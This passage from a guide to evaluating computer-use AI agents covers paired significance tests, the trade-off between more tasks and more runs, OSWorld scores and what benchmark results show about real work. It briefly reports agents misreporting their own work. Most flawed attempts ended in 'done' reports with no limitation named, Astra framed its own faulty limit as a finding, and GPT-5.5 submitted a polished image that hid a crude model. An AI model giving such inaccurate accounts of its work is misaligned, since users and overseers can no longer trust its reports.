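McNemar's test gives the probability of a split between b and c at least as uneven as the one observed if the agents were equally good, meaning each of these tasks was equally likely to favour either agent. Opus 4.8 leads by two or three tasks. At best, it completed everything Opus 4.7 did plus three more, but a split of 3 to 0 or 0 to 3 would still occur by chance a quarter of the time. If every task in the split favoured the same agent, there would have to be at least six for that probability to fall below 5%. One run of each agent on these tasks therefore can't establish a lead this small.

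Pairing matters more for the larger gap between Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 completed 14 tasks (13.0%). If Opus 4.8 completed 22, it led by eight tasks, or 7.4 percentage points. The conclusion depends on how many of the same tasks both models completed.

| Completed only by Opus 4.8 | Completed only by GPT-5.5 | 95% interval for the lead |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 2.5 to 12.3 points |
| 15 | 7 | −1.0 to 15.8 points |

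Each agent has the same score in both rows, but only the first row is good evidence that Opus 4.8 is better. Benchmark reports should therefore include each agent's result on every task.

Where those results aren't available, Wang (2025) offers a rule of thumb in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*. He compared many pairs of models and found that, on most of the benchmarks he examined, the standard error of a paired difference was about the same as that of a single score. For a score of around 20% on OSWorld 2.0, the standard error is about 3.9 points, so a lead of less than about 8 points is usually inconclusive.

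Passing such a test with one run of each agent isn't conclusive. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a small p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large arising by chance, can show that two runs differed without showing that the methods differ. A paired test accounts for ordinary variation between attempts but not for something that affected a whole run, such as a slow server or an unannounced model change, so the evaluator should repeat the comparison on another day.

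### More tasks or more repeats

Tasks differ in difficulty, and results on the same task differ between runs. Let V_task be the variance of an agent's true success rates across tasks, and V_run the average variance between attempts at the same task. With n tasks and r attempts at each:

variance of the score = V_task / n + V_run / (n × r)

More repeats reduce only the second term. Even unlimited runs on 108 tasks would leave the uncertainty from having only those tasks.

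Suppose an evaluator can run 300 attempts per agent, the average success rate is 50%, V_task is 0.15, and V_run is 0.10. The table shows the margin of error (1.96 standard errors) for a single score. The last column shows the margin for the difference between two similar agents, whose true success rates on the same task typically differ by about 10 points.

| Division of 300 attempts | One score | Difference between similar agents |
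|---|---|---|
| 300 tasks, 1 run each | ±5.7 points | ±5.2 points |
| 100 tasks, 3 runs each | ±8.4 points | ±5.4 points |
| 30 tasks, 10 runs each | ±14.3 points | ±6.2 points |

For measuring a single score, adding tasks is clearly better than repeating the same ones. Choosing repeats loses much less precision when two similar agents are paired, meaning compared task by task, because a hard task is hard for both and most of the variation between tasks cancels out. Wang found that after pairing, variation between runs was usually larger than variation between tasks. On HumanEval, a set of 164 coding problems, the smallest gap that an unpaired comparison of single runs could detect was about 11 points. Pairing reduced this to 8 points, and pairing with averaged repeats reduced it to between 2 and 4.

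The table assumes that extra tasks are free, but good ones take hours to build and check. If a new task costs A and an attempt costs B, the most precise score for a given budget comes from:

attempts per task = √((A / B) × (V_run / V_task))

If each task costs $500 and each attempt costs $25, the same variances as before give 3.7, so the evaluator should run each task three or four times. The evaluator can estimate the two variances from a small pilot that repeats a random sample of tasks. Repeating only the tasks that gave surprising results would bias the estimate.

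Repeats are the only way to gain precision when the set of tasks is fixed. The number of runs each agent needs is roughly:

runs = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / d²

Here, s is the standard deviation between runs and d is the difference to detect. The constants give an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. Bjarnason and colleagues found a typical s of 1.5 points on 500 tasks. They calculate that each agent would need two runs to detect a 5-point difference, nine runs for a 2-point difference, and 36 runs for a 1-point difference.

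Smaller benchmarks need more runs. If attempts at OSWorld 2.0's 108 tasks vary as much as those coding attempts did, s would be about 3.2 points. Confirming a true difference of 2.4 points between Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.7 would then take 29 runs of each. These runs would cost about $330,000 at the June prices, and they would show only which agent is better on those 108 tasks.

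## Deciding what a score shows about ability outside the benchmark

More runs can narrow a score's margin of error, but they can't show whether an agent would do as well at other work. In 2026, people looking at similar benchmarks disagreed about whether computer use was "solved". Some were describing different work, and their scores often measured different things.

### The dispute over whether computer use is solved

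The XLANG Lab released OSWorld 2.0 in June, when the best agent completed 20.6% of the benchmark's tasks. The lab concluded in *OSWorld 2.0* that agents were "still far from professional-level computer use". A month later, Steelman Labs' *Computer use is far from solved* (2026) reached the same conclusion but attributed the poor results to the way agents operate interfaces. The company is building an alternative to that method, so it has an interest in this explanation.

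By September, Furze (2026) had taken the opposite view in *Computer Using AI is Solved*, writing that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had solved computer use "for the most part". His evidence was a few simple examples, most of them from making the article itself. In December, the AI testing company Artificial Analysis published much stronger evidence in *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026).

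### Artificial Analysis's office tasks

The company wrote 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. Each gives the agent a short brief and some Office files to edit. The agent sees only screenshots and acts only through clicks and keystrokes, without access to the page structure or direct access to the files. Most tasks allow 120 turns. A program then checks the saved files item by item and gives partial credit.

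GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 98% on the 52 tasks, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 97%. Most of the points they lost were on two tasks that require following a drawn line. On the other 50 tasks, they scored between 99.5% and 100%. Opus lost points only on the two line-following tasks. It lost about one task's worth, so it earned roughly half the points on those two.

Reading errors caused between 48% and 100% of the points lost by each of the seven models that Artificial Analysis audited. Five models, including Terra and Opus, lost no points to clicking, typing or saving.

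Agents rarely reported these losses. Of 400 finished attempts that lost points, 349 (87%) ended with the agent reporting the work as done without naming any limitation. This is unsurprising, because an agent that misreads a number has no reason to doubt it. The 87% is a share of flawed attempts, and the share of "done" reports that are wrong can be much lower. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 attempts, 50 of them flawed, and reports all 950 correct ones as done. If it also reports 87% of the flawed ones as done, that adds about 44, so about 4% of its "done" reports would be wrong. But a user who checked only the attempts where the agent mentioned a problem would find only about six of the 50 flawed ones.

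The company argues that retries don't help much, because for four of the models, 29% to 54% of the losses were on items that the model got wrong every time. The other 46% to 71% were on items the model sometimes got right. A retry could recover some of those points, but only if somebody knew that the first attempt was wrong.

The company also ran the tasks without a browser, giving the models the files and a tool for running code. The top models scored two to three points higher this way than in the browser, at a third to half of the cost. An attempt by Opus cost $0.94 with code and $2.90 in the browser, while an attempt by Terra cost $0.087 with code and $0.17 in the browser. In the browser, Opus cost about 17 times as much as Terra for the same score.

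### Which claims conflict

The contrast between 98% and 20.6% exaggerates the disagreement, because the 98% is a partial score and the 20.6% is a binary completion rate. Claude Opus 4.8, which set the 20.6% record, had a partial score of 54.8%. The December tests also used newer models.

The remaining gap is mostly due to differences in the work. An agent in the office study receives the right files and a brief that states what to change. In OSWorld 2.0, it may have to find an employee number in an old claim, notice a new message or ask the user a question. An agent could be nearly perfect at the first kind of work and unreliable at the second.

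"Office work" in the December title is therefore broader than the evidence supports. The same company runs AA-Briefcase, a benchmark of projects that would take weeks and draw on thousands of emails, transcripts and other files. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*, the best model, Claude Fable 5, met every criterion on 3% of the tasks.

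Steelman Labs wrote that trivial actions in an interface remain hard for agents that work by taking a screenshot, reasoning and then acting, and that larger models wouldn't fix this. The December results contradict both claims for office software that waits for the user. They don't show whether the claims hold for screens that move, because none of the office tasks tests reaction time. The company cites WebGames, a benchmark of simple tasks that need an ordinary user's reaction time, where people succeed more than 95% of the time and models lag far behind.

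The two companies also disagree about code. Steelman Labs argues that agents waste effort by working around interfaces, and that clicking would be cheaper and more reliable. In the office study, code was cheaper and slightly more accurate. But those agents already had the files, whereas in Steelman Labs' examples the agent had to work out how a website communicated with its server before it could book a hotel or buy a train ticket. The office study also didn't test the cheaper way of clicking that Steelman Labs has in mind, in which a separate model handles the mouse and keyboard.

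Steelman Labs and the XLANG Lab cite the same attempts but disagree about why agents fail. Steelman Labs says agents bypassed the interface in most OSWorld 2.0 tasks. The XLANG Lab's labels record this in fewer than half of the attempts by either Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5. Steelman Labs' claim holds for GPT-5.5 only if every attempt made mainly through code counts as a bypass.

The lab and Steelman Labs also interpret the agents' use of effort differently. Agents spent 15.5% of their effort identifying things on the screen, 13.8% working out what tools do, and 12.8% extracting information. The lab describes this as effort spent understanding the task, while Steelman Labs describes most of it as effort spent seeing and clicking. The figures fit both descriptions, because reading a receipt involves both seeing the screen and understanding the claim. The lab's conclusion that agents mainly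 lose track of constraints and hidden information has better support, because it comes from reading the attempts as well as from how agents spent their effort.

The best binary score on OSWorld 2.0 has roughly doubled since July with the same basic loop of screenshots and actions, although Steelman Labs called larger models and more tokens "a dead end".

### Two score histories

The table shows the best results on OSWorld-Verified, the repaired version of OSWorld, at the end of three months and at the latest update in August 2026. The results are all binary completion rates and come from Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which reproduces the official results.

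| Date | Best model working from the screen alone | Best agent with a more elaborate harness |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Claude 4 Sonnet, 43.9% | Agent S2.5 with o3, 56.0% |
| October 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, 62.9% | Agent S3 with GPT-5, 69.9% |
| April 2026 | Holo3, 80.4% | OpenAPA with Gemini 3.1 Pro, 78.3% |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5, 86.0% | Intelligence-Indeed Agent, 90.2% |

Even official results need careful reading, because scores depend on how many attempts and steps an agent is allowed. Agent S3 chose one of ten attempts at each task. With a single attempt, it averaged 62.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 42.9% with 15 steps, 58.1% with 50 and 62.9% with 100, so a chart that mixed step limits could show a 20-point gain even though the model hadn't changed.

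OSWorld 2.0 has a shorter history. The next table compares the June record with the December 2026 leaderboard that Snorkel AI, a project partner, publishes.

| Agent | Binary completion (%) | Partial score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (June record) | 20.6 | 54.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.34 | 62.72 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 39.25 | 69.56 |
| Claude Opus 5, higher entry | 44.33 | 77.67 |
| Claude Opus 5, lower entry | 31.43 | 68.31 |

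Both Opus 5 entries list the same reasoning effort and tool setting, and the leaderboard doesn't explain the 13-point difference between their scores. The entries may come from different releases of the benchmark. The higher score may also leave out some tasks. No whole number of tasks out of 108 gives 44.33%, and the only fraction with a denominator of 108 or less that rounds to it is 43/97. Counting the other 11 tasks as failures would lower the score to 39.8%. The best official score has clearly risen since June, but "from 20.6% to somewhere between 31% and 44%" is a safer summary than "more than doubled".

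The leaderboard has no entry for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI reports a partial score of 72.6% for it, covering only the tasks that work without internet access. Claude Opus 5 scored 70.2% on the same measure. TechRadar's *GPT-6 Astra lays the foundations for a new way of reasoning* repeated both numbers as OSWorld 2.0 scores without saying they were partial. A reader who then saw Opus 5's 44.33% on the leaderboard might conclude that Astra was far ahead, although the gap on a common measure was 2.4 points.

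### What an OSWorld score measures

Epoch AI, a research organisation, reviewed the original OSWorld after its repair in July 2025. One author inspected all 361 tasks that most evaluations use, and another checked a sample. Most tasks take fewer than ten actions (clicks, text entries or key presses), and only 12% take more than 20. A typical task is to fill the background of an open image with green.

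The reviewers found that an agent could complete about 15% of the tasks in a terminal alone, and could replace much of the mouse work with scripts in another 30%. A higher score might therefore reflect better coding. This limits what the score shows about graphical interfaces, but it still shows something. Even if Claude Fable 5 had passed all of that 45% with code, it would have needed to pass about three quarters of the remaining tasks to reach 86.0%:

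(86.0 − 45) / 55 ≈ 75%

Some tasks mainly test whether an agent guesses what the writer meant. One instruction is to align "the first textbox" on three slides, which could mean moving the box or aligning the text inside it. The two reviewers disagreed about whether this was too ambiguous for the task to be valid. Epoch AI infers from people's 72% success rate that ambiguity affects at most 28% of tasks. The true share could be higher, because people may guess correctly on an ambiguous task.

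The tasks also change. About 10% depend on live websites, and the maintainers revised another 10% of the instructions in the months after the July 2025 update. Part of any rise in scores may come from easier or clearer tasks. Epoch AI concludes that a near-perfect score would mean a model can do simple, realistic tasks on Linux with popular open-source programs. This ability is useful but much narrower than general computer use.

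### Human baselines, task length and paid work

A human baseline is the score people get on the same tasks. Agents passed OSWorld's baseline of 72% by April 2026, but this doesn't show that they are better than professionals. The baseline came from college students, some of whom were probably learning programs such as GIMP as they went. Faulty tasks also caused some of their failures. A more informative baseline would come from people who do the work for a living, with the same instructions, time limit and grader as the agents. It would also help show the highest possible score.

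METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses people's working time instead. Its time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, at which a model succeeds half the time. If a task takes a person time t, the model's horizon is h, and b controls how quickly success falls with length, the curve can be written as:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵇ)

With b = 1 and a horizon of one hour, the model would complete 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. A one-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean anyone can rely on the model for an hour of work.

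This measure makes sense only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for agents. In June, longer tasks on OSWorld 2.0 were harder for agents, though not consistently, and no agent in the lab's breakdown reached 50% even on tasks of under 45 minutes. Estimating a horizon from those results would mean extending the curve beyond the data.

The assumption that tasks are harder for agents when they take people longer fails on paid freelance work. The Remote Labor Index gives agents 240 real projects, such as architectural drawings, animations and data analysis. Human evaluators judge whether each result is at least as good as the one a professional was paid for. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the success rate stayed level or rose slightly as the professional's working time increased. An agent may fail to transcribe music that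 a professional can transcribe quickly, but finish in minutes coding work that takes a professional hours. A time horizon measured on programming tasks is therefore weak evidence of how well agents can do other jobs.

Scores on the index have risen quickly. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects in October 2025 and 15.8% by mid-2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives 41.3% for Fable 5.2 in November, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Better harnesses probably contributed to the rise. For the mid-2026 runs, the Center for AI Safety let each agent work for up to 24 hours and added a second agent that criticised the work until it approved the result or the budget ran out.

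This measure needs human judges. The center built an automated judge and adjusted it to match human verdicts on older models, but the automated judge then gave Claude Opus 4.8 a success rate of 18.8%, while people gave it 8.3%. This is partly because checking the work requires the same software skills as doing it. For example, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was crude and had no surface textures. A judge that looked only at the picture would have missed those flaws.

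The index is the most direct of these links to paid work, but it is weighted towards design and media. An accounting firm would learn more from a test like the one in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), which gave models the organisation's own tasks and applied the standard it expects of employees. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the criteria on average, yet a manager would have rejected or returned every piece of work. In one piece, Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs in its experiment couldn't produce an answer, then presented those failures as a finding about the models it was testing.

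### Wording a conclusion

A careful conclusion names the agent, the date, the work, the interface and the kind of score. Any claim about other work should come in a separate sentence with its own evidence. For the office study, an evaluator could write:

In December 2026, GPT-6.1 Terra earned 98% of the available points on 52 tasks that involved editing supplied Office files in a browser, using screenshots, clicks and keystrokes. It lost no points to errors in clicking, typing or saving. It will probably do well at similar edits to other files, but the tasks didn't test whether it can find the right files or notice that a brief is wrong.

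The word "probably" marks a small inference from these edits to similar ones. A claim about a whole job would need results from work that includes the job's other demands. The table applies the same approach to other scores.

| Score | Reasonable conclusion | Unsupported conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 86.0% on OSWorld-Verified | Claude Fable 5 can do most short tasks in common Linux programs | It is better than skilled people at using computers |
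| 44.33% binary completion on OSWorld 2.0 | Claude Opus 5 fully completed fewer than half of the long workflows in its best entry | It can do 44% of professional computer work |
| 77.67% partial score on OSWorld 2.0 | Its average attempt passed more than three quarters of the weighted checks | It completed three quarters of the tasks |
| 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index | Claude Fable 5.2 matched or beat a paid professional on about two in five projects | It could replace two in five freelancers |

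Which result matters depends on the decision it will inform. If a person will check each spreadsheet anyway, the partial-credit score indicates how much correcting they may have to do, although the remaining mistakes could be the hardest to fix. For an agent that will send payments without review, it matters more how often the agent fully completes the task and how often it wrongly reports success.

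### Repairing, retiring or replacing a benchmark

When scores approach the maximum, the evaluator should first read the remaining failures, because defective tasks can cause a large share of them. If every OSWorld-Verified task with a major problem in the automated audit were impossible, no agent could score above 83.7%. The records of 86.0% and 90.2% exceed that ceiling, so agents can pass some of those tasks. The leading agent now fails 9.8% of tasks, close to the 10% in which Epoch AI found serious errors. The two groups won't match exactly, because some of those errors make a task too easy, but checking the failed tasks would be more useful than ranking agents by their last few points.

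A benchmark is worth repairing if people still need to know about the ability it measures and sound tasks still separate the agents. If sound tasks no longer do, the evaluator should stop using the benchmark to rank the top agents. The office study has reached this point, because the order of its top four models depends on two tasks about drawn lines, which are a poor basis for choosing office software. Artificial Analysis also tried to make the tasks harder by revising them until a model failed, removing shortcuts, and adding more of whatever had caused failures. None of this produced fair tasks that separated the top models on browser use.

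A retired benchmark can still show when an update has broken something that used to work, distinguish between smaller models, and reveal differences in speed between models with the same score. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 have the same score, but the company estimates that an office task takes Astra 1.5 minutes and Opus 7.8 minutes.

Evaluators should choose a replacement benchmark to fit the claim they now want to test, because a harder benchmark may measure a different ability. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists 14 older evaluations as "legacy". The company has replaced some with newer versions, as with Terminal-Bench, and others with harder selections of questions. A harder selection covers the same subject but gives more weight to whatever current models find difficult, including any faulty questions that remain.

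If a test drops each task that agents master, its results will always look like failure, however much work the agents have taken over. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and their organisation now partly automates that work. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met the employee standard. Evaluators should therefore report the number of removed tasks with the score.

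To connect an old benchmark to its replacement, the evaluator should run the same agents on both. The XLANG Lab did this when it introduced OSWorld 2.0. Agents that scored 79–83% on the original completed about 13–21% of the new tasks. Since the agents were the same, the drop came from the change in tasks. Without those paired results, a chart joining the two benchmarks would seem to show agents getting worse in the summer of 2026.
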